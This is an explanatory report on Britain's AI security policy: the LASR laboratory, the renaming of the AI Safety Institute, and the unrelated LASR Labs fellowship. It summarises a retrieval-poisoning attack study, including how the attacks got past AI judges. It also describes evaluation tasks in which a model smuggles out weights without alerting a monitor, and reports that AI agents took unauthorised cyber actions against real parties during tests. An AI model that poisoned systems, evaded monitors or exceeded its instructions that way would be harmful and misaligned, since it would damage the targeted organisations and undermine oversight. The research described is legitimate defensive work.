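# The UK Laboratory for AI Security Research and the shift of British AI policy toward security

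## The AI Safety Institute, Britain's cyber agencies and an unrelated fellowship called LASR Labs

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a British public-private partnership that funds research on attacks against artificial intelligence (AI) systems and on AI's effect on national security. The government launched it in November 2024. Three months later, ministers changed the name of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the state body that tests the most capable AI models, to the AI Security Institute. How much else changed depends on the institute's original aims and on what people meant by "safety" and "security" when they wrote its remit. LASR Labs, a research fellowship in London, shares the laboratory's abbreviation but has little else in common with it.

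### How the institute began

The institute started as a taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* lists its successive names as the Foundation Model Taskforce, the Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Sunak promised the institute on 26 October 2023. A week later, in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), told the chair of a House of Lords committee that the taskforce was moving into this "more permanent structure".

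Donelan's letter is dated 2 November, the second day of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. That day, in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK Government described the institute as the first of its kind in the world and named the United States, Singapore and the AI company Google DeepMind among its partners.

Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute took over only the taskforce's safety research and model testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept the taskforce's other two jobs, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. The institute therefore began with a narrower brief than the taskforce, focused entirely on risk.

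According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that founded the institute, the government had put an initial £100 million into the taskforce. The government promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much. The institute also got priority access to publicly funded computing power, including the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, went on to chair the institute, and the taskforce's researchers became its first staff.

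DSIT gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The body tested advanced models, did basic research on how to make them safer, and passed information between companies, governments, academics and the public. It also housed the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI risk led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The institute had no power over companies. DSIT wrote that it was "not a regulator" and that it would neither certify models as safe nor take responsibility for decisions to release them. Companies would share information voluntarily and could refuse without breaking any rule. The leading developers had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their models, but the government would only "seek" the same access for the institute. Because the institute's remit rested on a policy paper, ministers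 could change its emphasis without new legislation. DSIT had also written in the paper that the institute would adjust its activities as the field developed.

### Which risks it covered

The institute planned its first tests in four areas, which the table sorts by where the harm comes from. DSIT did not draw this distinction in this form, but the later argument about the institute's name depends on it.

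| Area | What the institute planned to examine | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Whether a model helps people commit cybercrime, misuse biology or chemistry, acquire weapons or run disinformation campaigns | A malicious user |
| System safety and security | Whether attackers can break a model's safeguards or exploit poorly protected model files | An attacker who targets the AI system |
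| Societal impacts | Bias, discrimination, psychological harm, loss of privacy, damage to democracy and to trust in institutions | Mostly ordinary use, with no hostile intent |
| Loss of control | Whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to attempts to stop it | The AI system itself |

Security was already part of the institute's remit in 2023, before it was renamed. The remit included dual-use capabilities and system security, and DSIT stated that "both AI safety and security are in scope". DSIT also gave a reason for state involvement: some tests touch on national security and need secret knowledge that only governments have. The institute was to draw on the expertise of the defence and intelligence community for these tests.

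The plan also covered societal impacts, though. Government Business' *UK launches AI Safety Institute* reported risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers. DSIT's examples of possible research included techniques to find bias in training data, ways to reduce the filter bubbles that personalised assistants might create, and processes that would give more people a say in how developers build models. None of these problems involves an enemy. A model that gives worse advice to one group of people than to another does harm, but that harm is hard to describe as a matter of national security.

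DSIT listed persuasion under dual-use capabilities, because a hostile state could use a persuasive model for propaganda, but it also listed manipulation under societal impacts. An experiment on how far a chatbot can shift people's political views could fall under either category.

Loss of control is harder to classify as a security issue. It means that an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. DSIT described such events as accidents, which don't require an attacker. But it also reported that some experts feared "catastrophic and permanent consequences", which is damage on a scale that governments normally treat as a security matter. Unlike bias, loss of control therefore counts as a security issue if the test is the size of the damage, but not if security requires an adversary.

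### What "safety" and "security" meant

DSIT attached working definitions to its paper and acknowledged that people in the field disagreed about the terms. It defined AI safety as "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI", whether or not anyone intended them. The definition covered harm to one person as well as to the whole world, and the harm could be physical, psychological, social or economic. A chatbot that encourages a distressed user to do something dangerous is a safety problem under this definition.

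AI security was a much narrower term. It meant protecting AI models, and systems that contain them, from malicious people who want to disrupt, damage, steal or leak them. Stealing a company's model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, is a breach of AI security. The definition covered both ordinary hacking and adversarial machine learning, which means attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI, such as tampering with a model's training data.

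These definitions have an odd result. If a terrorist gets help from a chatbot to make a chemical weapon, the AI is the tool and nobody has attacked it. Under DSIT's wording of 2023 that is a question of AI safety, though most people would reach for the word "security". Two longer phrases avoid the muddle:

- Security of AI is the protection of AI systems from attack, tampering or theft. It matches DSIT's definition of AI security. An example is an intruder who gets into a power company's network by way of an AI system that the company has installed there.
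- Security from AI is the protection of people and states from harm done with or by AI systems. An example is a criminal gang that uses AI to break into a hospital's computers and hold its files to ransom.

The Laboratory for AI Security Research uses "AI security" for both kinds of threat, describing its purpose as better detecting, disrupting and deterring "threats to and from AI". In the year between the institute's founding paper and the laboratory's launch, the phrase therefore came to cover much of what DSIT had called safety. A reader who counts how often "safety" and "security" occur in British documents from the two years will overestimate how much the subject matter changed.

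### GCHQ, the NCSC and Dstl

While the institute was recruiting, older parts of the state also had reasons to study AI. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, intercepts communications abroad and helps to protect Britain's own. Its public arm is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). According to NCSC's *What we do*, the government formed the centre in 2016 from parts of GCHQ, the domestic security service MI5 and other departments. It advises businesses, public bodies and individuals, helps organisations recover from attacks, and leads the defence against hackers, criminals and hostile states. UK Government's *National Cyber Security Centre* describes it as a "bridge between industry and government", which is roughly the role someone must play in a public-private laboratory.

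The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, does research for the armed forces and pays universities and companies to do more. AI security is a practical concern for Dstl because a military that relies on software to recognise vehicles in drone footage has to know whether an enemy can fool that software. Dstl also has to consider what an enemy could do with its own AI.

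In January 2024, the NCSC publicly set out its concerns about security from AI. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat* judged that AI would "almost certainly" make cyber attacks more numerous and more damaging over the next two years. British intelligence analysts use a common scale that ties each such phrase to a range of probabilities, and the NCSC applies it to every judgement of this kind. When it published the assessment, the NCSC singled out ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as a threat that AI would increase.

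NCSC's follow-up, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, judged that the growing use of AI in British organisations' technology, including critical infrastructure, "almost certainly" gave attackers more places to get in. An attacker with AI tools may well target a system that runs on AI, so an agency responsible for keeping networks safe has little reason to study AI-assisted attacks without also studying attacks on AI systems. This helps to explain why the laboratory took on both. The judgements do not address bias or discrimination, which is unsurprising for a cyber security agency.

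### LASR Labs

LASR Labs, short for London AI Safety Research Labs, is a training and research programme for people who want a career in AI safety. It previously ran as AI Safety Hub Labs, but it used the LASR abbreviation publicly before the government did. Robertson (2024) was already advertising the programme under its present name on 7 October 2024, the month before the government launched its laboratory.

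The programme is full-time, in person and lasts 13 weeks. In the first week, participants criticise several proposed projects and say which they prefer. The organisers then put them in teams of three or four under an experienced supervisor, and each team spends the remaining 12 weeks writing and submitting a paper. LASR Labs offers £15,000 for living costs for the January to April 2027 round; the summer 2026 round offered £11,000, according to Nawab (2026). Applicants need technical ability but no particular degree or career. Past participants include undergraduates, an engineer who had spent a decade at Google, and people with PhDs in physics and chemistry who had not worked in the field before. In 2025, three of the programme's papers were accepted to the main conference of NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning.

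Arcadia Impact, a London charity, counts the fellowship among its projects. The Charity Commission's *Arcadia Impact* shows that the charity has been registered since February 2025 and that its purposes include education about catastrophic risks, especially those from AI. Much of the known funding comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records a grant of £230,010 for the fellowship, and its *Arcadia Impact EA and AI Group Support in London* describes a grant of £1,256,600 to Arcadia Impact for several purposes, including an office and LASR Labs.

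A July 2026 paper gives a fair idea of what the fellows do. Interpretability researchers, who look inside models to learn how they work, often test their tools on "model organisms", language models deliberately trained to have a hidden habit that the tool should find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) examines whether these tests are too easy. The team used seven training methods to give each of 61 small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a liking for Italian food, or a tendency to bring up submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried four interpretability tools on them.

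How easily the tools found a quirk still varied greatly with how the model had acquired it. The tools often did worse when the team had mixed the quirk into a normal stage of training, which is closer to how a real fault would arise, than when it had added the quirk afterwards. They also often did worse on 96 further models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model. Good scores on the usual test models are therefore weak evidence that a tool would catch a real problem. This is research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and the experiment involves no attacker trying to break into a system.

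The Laboratory for AI Security Research lists its partners as the government, the universities of Oxford and Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) and the innovation company Plexal. LASR Labs is not on that list, and it claims no link to the laboratory in its call for applicants.

The fellowship does have informal ties to the institute. LASR Labs names three AISI researchers among its recent supervisors, from the institute's teams on alignment, model transparency and the science of evaluations, and some of its alumni now work there. Arcadia Impact also had a contract with the institute, which paid it from January 2025 to manage a free public collection of AI tests. The collection held more than 90 tests that September, according to Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*. This project was separate from the fellowship and has since left the charity. Olive's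 *An update on Generality Labs* reports that the project's team became an independent organisation in July 2026.

Readers can usually tell from context which LASR is meant. If a text mentions GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl or Plexal, discusses cyber security, or gives the web domain lasr.ac.uk, it is referring to the government's laboratory. Cohorts, stipends, supervisors and papers on alignment point to the fellowship, whose domain is lasrlabs.org. The absence of "Labs" does not rule out the fellowship, which often shortens its own name to "LASR". Location doesn't distinguish the two either, because the fellowship is in London and Plexal runs a "LASR Hub" for the laboratory there.

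## What the laboratory has funded and produced since November 2024

### The launch

Pat McFadden, the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, announced the laboratory on 25 November 2024 at a NATO conference on cyber defence in London. Most of his speech, *Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster's speech to the NATO Cyber Defence Conference*, was about Russia. He described Russian attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid, airports and mobile networks. Some of these attacks had disabled the air raid warning system in Kyiv. Groups aligned with the Russian state had also claimed responsibility for at least nine cyber attacks on NATO members.

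McFadden said that in the previous year the United States had for the first time publicly accused a state, North Korea, of using AI for malicious cyber activity. He said North Korea had tried to use it to speed up malware development and scan for security gaps. He expected other states to follow and wanted the allies to "stay one step ahead in this new AI arms race". The laboratory was the first measure in his speech for doing this. It would get £8.2 million from the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for national security work across several departments.

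McFadden did not say that Russia had used AI in any of these attacks, so the case for the laboratory rested on one example and a forecast. The example was of a threat from AI. McFadden did not mention attacks on AI systems themselves, although most of the work the laboratory has since described publicly is about such attacks. *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* (2024), a trade-press article published the next day, called the official announcement "somewhat vague".

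The laboratory is a shared funding programme whose researchers work at their own institutions. McFadden placed it "at the University of Oxford", but on the same day LASR (2024) described a partnership in which Oxford was one of several members. In *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership*, the university claimed only "a lead role".

The official lists of partners differ. The launch announcement listed ten, including Dstl and the AI Safety Institute. The University of Oxford lists eight and leaves those two out.

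### Who does what

After the partners' first joint event, Plexal's *LASR work commences* set out the division of work. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* adds some detail on the Turing Institute and the government.

| Partner | Its part in the laboratory |
|---|---|
| University of Oxford | Doctoral research in computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics and statistics; studies of AI supply chains and of how well prepared countries are |
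| Turing Institute | Research on weaknesses in AI models, on detecting interference with them and on safeguards against malicious use; joint programmes with universities in Britain and allied countries |
| Queen's University Belfast | A hub where companies and academics develop security technology based on AI |
| Plexal | Work with industry, from start-ups to large companies, and a shared space in London |
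| Government | Public money, and work with companies to turn findings into tools for both civilian and security use |

The Belfast team brought existing projects to the laboratory. Some antivirus programs use AI to recognise malware, and an attacker can try to disguise malicious code so that the AI classifies it as harmless. Researchers at Queen's were already working on detectors that resist this. They were also working on formal verification of the AI models in self-driving vehicles, which uses mathematical proof to check how the models will behave.

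Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, which studies how countries defend their networks, took on the questions about supply chains. Most organisations that use AI download or rent a model that someone else trained, often on data that a third party collected, and can do little to check whether anyone tampered with the model before it reached them.

### The money

The government called its funding model "catalytic". It would provide a first round of £8.22 million and invite industry to invest as well, according to *UK launches LASR at NATO Cyber Defence Conference*, a notice from the defence industry's trade body, ADS. The government also wanted foreign partners, starting with NATO allies and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

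The obvious test of such a model is how much private money follows the public money. Oxford, one of the partners, expected "substantial industry participation", which a company could provide without investing, for example by sending engineers to a workshop. Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* is more specific, reporting that the government encouraged companies to "invest in the partnership to support future research".

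The first progress report came on 7 May 2025, at the CyberUK conference in Manchester. McFadden (2025), in *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, said that the laboratory had so far funded:

- 10 doctorates at Oxford
- a team of 9 researchers at the Turing Institute
- research at 8 other universities, including Queen's and Lancaster

McFadden promised another £7 million "over the next financial year", which brought the announced total to £15.22 million. Britain's financial year starts in April, so the phrase strictly meant the year from April 2026, but he may have meant the one that had just begun.

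These figures count the places and posts that the laboratory had funded. They do not measure research findings, which it was too early to assess in May 2025. A British doctorate usually takes three or four years, so few of the ten students are likely to finish before 2028.

The laboratory's funding is small compared with the institute's. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised the institute an additional £120 million in October 2026. That is nearly eight times the total announced for the laboratory in May 2025. The same package included £100 million for a new laboratory to defend against biological threats.

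It is unclear how much public money LASR has received since May 2025, but Oxford was still hiring for it that December. The University of Oxford's *LASR Operations Manager* (2025) advertised a post paying up to £58,265 to manage the programme's budget, contracts and reporting. The post was open-ended but depended on grant funding. A year after LASR's launch, the university warned applicants of a "fast-moving environment with minimal precedent".

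The successful candidate also had to pass two levels of security vetting. The second, developed vetting, allows regular access to top secret material, which university administrators rarely need. Some of the laboratory's work is therefore probably secret, so a short list of publications would not prove that it had done little.

### Cisco and the calls to small companies

At CyberUK, McFadden also named the American networking company Cisco as the laboratory's first technology partner. Cisco would work with GCHQ and the NCSC, run challenges for innovators around the country and build a "demonstrator" in the North West of England, to show how scientists and entrepreneurs could manage the risks of AI together. Neither McFadden nor the accompanying UK government press release, *Cyber sector is target for growth as Government supports businesses*, gave a figure for Cisco's spending.

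The first challenge concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, such as reading a customer's email and then issuing a refund. An attacker who fools an agent may get it to take an action, not just give a bad answer as a chatbot would. Plexal ran the programme with Cisco's support for ten weeks from late August 2025. It offered funding, mentoring and access to tools to small companies, which had to build and test a product in one of three areas.

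The first was protection for the wider network in which agents find and deal with one another. The second was security tools for the infrastructure that agents run on. The third combined confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield data even while a computer is working on it, with retrieval, in which an AI system looks things up in a collection of documents before it answers.

Ministers have since announced, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that the NCSC and the institute were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, because such incidents could spread faster than the emergencies governments normally plan for.

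The second programme dealt with supply chains. LASR's *Plexal and Cisco call on UK SMEs to secure AI supply chain* (2025) invited small and medium-sized British companies to take part from 1 December 2025. The programme officially started on 23 February 2026 with an event at the offices of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, where companies pitched their ideas. The agenda also covered the use of AI to attack critical national infrastructure, so the laboratory's work still included some attention to threats from AI.

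The dates of the later calls are hard to reconcile. LASR says it posted its supply-chain opportunity on 14 March 2026, three weeks after the official start, with a deadline in July. It dates the call on agents to January 2026, though Plexal's programme on agents had finished in October 2025. It also gives a January date for a call on AI infrastructure, meaning the computers, networks and access controls behind AI systems. There may have been second rounds, or the dates may be wrong. In May 2026 LASR's home page still had dummy Latin text in place of descriptions of live opportunities.

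The government wanted this work to produce economic growth as well as security. In the Manchester speech, McFadden compared cyber security to the insurance that Lloyd's of London once sold to the world's shipping, which Britain could export because it had learned early to manage a risk. The cyber sector already had over 2,000 businesses, about 67,000 jobs and revenue of more than £13 billion. It had reached that size before the laboratory had any results to sell, so further growth would be little evidence of LASR's contribution.

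The number of companies that finished the programmes, the products they sold and the investment they raised would be better evidence, but the partners do not appear to have published any of these, or a total for private contributions. They can cite one large corporate partner and at least two programmes for small companies. Oxford predicted this kind of participation, but it does not yet show that public money has attracted private money on any scale.

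### The research

LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* names the same three subjects as the calls to industry: supply chains, agents and infrastructure. All three are mainly about the security of AI. An undated programme for an event in Oxford, GCSCC's *AI Security Research Showcases*, gives a closer view. It has four talks under the laboratory's name:

- Ihsen Alouani of Queen's on recent attacks that break the guardrails of AI agents
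- Cagatay Yucel of Oxford on "AI Kill Planes", which the title calls a new threat model for AI
- Darren Lewis of Plexal on how AI is changing cyber security in critical national infrastructure
- Stuart Nelson of Plexal on the British market for AI security

Half of the talks came from the partner that deals with industry, and one of those was about the market. Lewis also had an hour for the projects from the call on agents. Alouani's title refers to the "alignment" of agents, which is the subject of the unrelated LASR Labs fellowship. Alignment and security overlap when a developer trains an agent to refuse harmful requests and an attacker looks for a way to undo that training. The GCSCC programme also lists Alouani as chief executive of a company called Upper Bound, but does not connect the company with the laboratory's funding.

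LASR's papers are harder to trace because it describes its research areas in general terms and doesn't list publications under them. To count them, an outsider has to check the acknowledgements of individual papers. The Turing Institute publishes on the laboratory's subjects. For instance, its researchers worked with the AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic on an October 2025 study of poisoned training data.

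Another Turing paper, *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025), is an example of research on the security of AI. All six authors work at the Turing Institute, but it is uncertain whether the laboratory paid for any of the research. The paper examines systems that search a collection of documents and pass the most relevant pages to a language model, which then writes an answer. The systems tested were of a newer kind that treats each page as a picture, so that it can use charts and tables as well as text. The paper tests whether an attacker could corrupt the answers by adding a single doctored page to the collection.

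Such an attack works only if the search model retrieves the doctored page and the model that writes the answer then produces the output the attacker wants. The team made small changes to the pixels of an irrelevant page until both happened. In some attacks they tried to plant a false answer to one chosen question, and in others they tried to make the system useless by spoiling its answers to every question. They tested the attacks on two public collections of 1,000 and 1,538 pages, using three search models and three answering models.

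The table shows how often the search models picked the doctored page in the smaller collection when the attacker knew exactly which models the system used.

| Attacker's aim | Result | Older search model | Two newer search models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen question | Page ranked first | 100% | 40–80% |
| One chosen question | Page in the top five | 100% | 80–100% |
| Every question | Page ranked first | 90–98% | 0% |
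| Every question | Page in the top five | 99–100% | 5–19% |

The attack that targets one question is more worrying than the one that targets every question, which largely failed against newer search models. The single-question attack worked fairly often even against those models, and its doctored page never came up for unrelated questions, so staff using the system for other things would have no reason to notice it.

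Attackers who did not know the system's models did much worse. A page the team had tuned to a different set of models never came up. The team also asked two commercial AI models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to produce a misleading page, which takes no technical skill. Gemini's pages came up often but barely changed the answers. GPT-5's pages had more effect but ranked first in only 20–40% of runs. Neither approach could spoil the answers to every question.

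Shereen and colleagues then tested defences. Passing five pages to the answering model instead of one weakened the effect of the bad page, but an attacker who prepared for this could still beat the older search model. The team also tested three AI judges, which checked whether each answer was relevant and matched its sources. Two of them caught nearly every attack, but the attack got through once the team trained it against them. The team concluded that a judge does not make these systems robust.

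That conclusion may be too pessimistic. An attack trained against one judge did not work on the others, so an organisation that keeps its choice of judge secret should get some protection. The answering models were also small, with fewer than four billion weights each, and larger ones might behave differently.

### The Turing Institute's turn to defence

The Turing Institute, which employs the laboratory's team of nine, has come under pressure from the government and its own staff since it joined. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute to demand that it put defence and national security at the centre of its work and change its leadership. He added that the government might review the institute's long-term funding. In August staff complained to the Charity Commission and warned that the threat to funding could cause the institute to collapse. Jean Innes,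 the chief executive who had welcomed the laboratory at its launch, announced in September that she would step down.

The Turing Institute already had a defence and national security programme, which worked closely with the government and took on the laboratory's research. Kyle wanted this programme to become the institute's core. The argument against this is that the institute is meant to serve all of data science and AI, and every researcher it moves to defence leaves one fewer for medicine or the environment. The change also has a downside for the laboratory, which relies on the institute to bring in other universities and gains little from a partner whose future is in doubt.

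Some critics had called for the government to wind down the Alan Turing Institute, but a midterm review found "positive progress" on value for taxpayers' money, Times Higher Education reported on 30 November 2026 in *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’*.

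## The renaming of the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 and its work since

Peter Kyle announced on 14 February 2025 that the government's AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute, five months before he told the Turing Institute to put defence first. He made the announcement at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of ministers, generals and diplomats. On 24 February he explained his reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, and in a written statement to Parliament.

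### What Kyle changed and what he kept

The UK government said in its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". It gave chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. Weapons and cyber attacks had been in the institute's remit since 2023, so fraud and child sexual abuse were the newer examples.

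Kyle created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. He also announced that the institute would assess frontier AI with Dstl. This may have partly continued existing work, because Kyle (2025) told Onwurah that the institute's scientists already worked closely with Dstl on models' scientific abilities.

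In the same letter, Kyle wrote that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can run it and try to remove its safeguards. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just surprised the industry with a cheap and capable open model, and Kyle mentioned it near the start of his speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*.

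The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle told Onwurah that this would bring it into line with what the public expected of such a body.

Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", although the government called the announcement a "reset" in the same press release. In his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he wrote that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That claim is hard to reconcile with the founding paper of 2023, in which DSIT listed bias and discrimination among the institute's subjects.

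It is easier to defend as a description of the staff's earlier work. The AI Security Institute's blog has just over twenty posts from the year before the renaming, and judging by their titles and summaries, none is mainly about bias. Kyle seems to have ruled out a line of work that the institute had planned but hardly begun.

Near the end of the letter, he left open the possibility of loss of control. He cited the international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and he added that Britain must not ignore such risks. The announcement of 14 February had not mentioned loss of control, so anyone who read only that could easily conclude that the institute had dropped the subject.

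### Paris, Washington and the growth plan

The timing made it easier to read the renaming as political. Earlier that week, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*. It also cited worries about global governance and national security.

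American politicians were also trying to remove the word "safety". Axios, which reported the British plan before Kyle announced it, noted that members of Congress wanted to rename the US AI Safety Institute. A bill that cleared committee in 2024 would have set up a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability".

The government also had an economic motive. In January it had published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, its programme for using AI to raise growth, and Kyle presented the institute as necessary to the plan's success because people would not adopt a technology they did not trust. On the day of the renaming he announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to explore how AI could improve public services. The government's new Sovereign AI unit, rather than the institute, had negotiated the agreement. However, the institute tests Anthropic's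 models, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in the same press release to keep working closely with the institute.

### The critics and the government's answers

Kyle said the institute was renamed because the old label had been misleading. In a video report by Brooksl, he said he wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed that its focus "from the start has been on security".

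Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, interpreted the change as part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Donald Trump. Kyle in effect replied that he had reached his view over the six or seven months he had worked with the institute, most of them while Joe Biden was president. The government's launch of the Laboratory for AI Security Research supports his account, because it came before Trump took office and the laboratory already covered threats both to and from AI. Washington may still have influenced the timing and wording of the change. Kyle was careful to tell Parliament that American companies had "led the way" on security risks, while promising to test every country's models.

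The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation that studies the effects of AI on society, objected to the loss of attention to social harms. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director there, told Meyer that the harms of bias, discrimination and invasion of privacy were well established and that it was unclear who would now deal with them. Kyle replied in his letter that his department would handle bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations adopt AI safely.

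This is only a partial answer, because both programmes help organisations that build or adopt particular systems. As Kyle described them, neither examines the most capable models before release, which the institute is specially placed to do.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, was worried instead about the partnership with Dstl, which she took as a sign that Britain wanted to use frontier AI for defence. Such models have security weaknesses, and an enemy may be able to extract sensitive data from them. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that the institute might investigate this, but warned that superficial tests could lead to the systems being declared safe too early. She wanted evaluators who were independent of partnerships with industry.

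Kyle's letter does not address Khlaaf's concern about the institute's independence. Her concern is reasonable, because the institute depends on companies for early access to their models. It has still published findings that embarrass both Anthropic and OpenAI, including several described below.

### Money and staff

The renaming did not bring a larger budget at first. DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four financial years, which it described as enough to "maintain current operations". The flat £60 million would buy less each year as prices and salaries rose. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the four-year total of £240 million came from the £2 billion ministers had set aside for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, so the institute's testing was formally part of the growth programme.

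The larger increase, of £120 million, came in October 2026, after the institute had moved to the centre of government. It added half as much again to the four-year plan. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) links the money to tests of new AI systems and to technical standards, and lists it under "AI Security" alongside funding for biological and cyber defence.

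The institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and now says it has more than 100 technical staff. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, was running it by December 2025, which fits Kyle's promise of closer ties with the national security community.

### Crime and social harms

In May 2025 the institute published its priorities. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* names six areas of risk:

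- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, which includes chemistry and biology
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- human influence

Criminal misuse was the clearest addition. To see how readily models help with crime, the institute and other parts of government wrote a set of requests, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. They reworded each request many times and tried the different versions on a range of models. Another model then graded every answer as a refusal, an insubstantial reply or substantial help. AISI acknowledged that the method covered only text and single exchanges. The method also measures willingness, and a model may agree to help but give advice that a criminal could have found with a search engine, so the institute planned to compare people who had a model with people who had only the internet. It has since published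 work on fraud and on preventing AI-generated images of child abuse.

The institute's societal resilience team was also new in 2025, which weakens the claim that the institute had abandoned social harms. The team was to study overreliance on AI, labour market disruption, unreliable health advice, and markets in which many AI agents interact. Its topics did not include bias and discrimination.

Fortune (2025) reported that the institute would also stop working on disinformation spread with AI. Kyle had not announced this, and the work continued. In September 2025 the institute published a large study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters. On 4 December the journal *Science* published the institute's experiments on political persuasion. The researchers found that how developers train and instruct a chatbot affects its persuasiveness more than the model's size does, and that the methods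 that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Two weeks later the AI Security Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on tests of more than 30 advanced systems. The report also covered the use of chatbots for emotional support, which about a third of people in Britain had tried. This subject counts as security only under a very broad definition, because someone who confides in a chatbot is not under attack. In 2026 the institute studied flattery by chatbots and, with the government's Future of Work Unit, how much AI speeds up office tasks.

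The institute still works on social harms, and in some respects does more of this work than before, but it now studies how AI influences people and disrupts institutions and leaves unfair treatment of particular groups to others. Birtwistle was right about bias, but his broader fear, reported by UKAuthority, that the institute might now work only on national security has not come true.

### Loss of control and alignment

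Meyer also wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok", which was wrong, or at least premature. On 11 March 2025, less than four weeks after the renaming, the institute published its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. The agenda that followed in May assigned three teams to the subject.

One team tests whether models could escape human control. It built 50 tasks that cover the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out a set of model weights while doing a legitimate job, without alerting an AI monitor. The control team looks for ways to limit the damage if a model acts against its operators, such as monitoring it or restricting what it can access. The alignment team aims to prevent models from attempting harm and has started with honesty, since a deceptive system could hide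 its other faults. AISI wants methods that would still work on superintelligent systems, which means planning much further ahead than national security agencies usually do.

The institute also funds outside research on alignment. It chose the first 60 projects for its Alignment Project in February 2026, when the programme's total funding reached £27 million. That is well above the £15.22 million that ministers had announced for LASR by May 2025, though some of the £27 million comes from partners rather than public funds. A separate £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project for research on misuse and on protecting critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

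In July 2026, during an institute cyber evaluation with open internet access, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into public open-source software. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reported that the institute knew of no real-world harm.

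In a test of what criminals might do with a model, models had exceeded their instructions. The institute tightened the security of its tests and investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of the same type more often than OpenAI's earlier models. None of this work fits easily under "safety" or "security" alone.

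### Cyber evaluations

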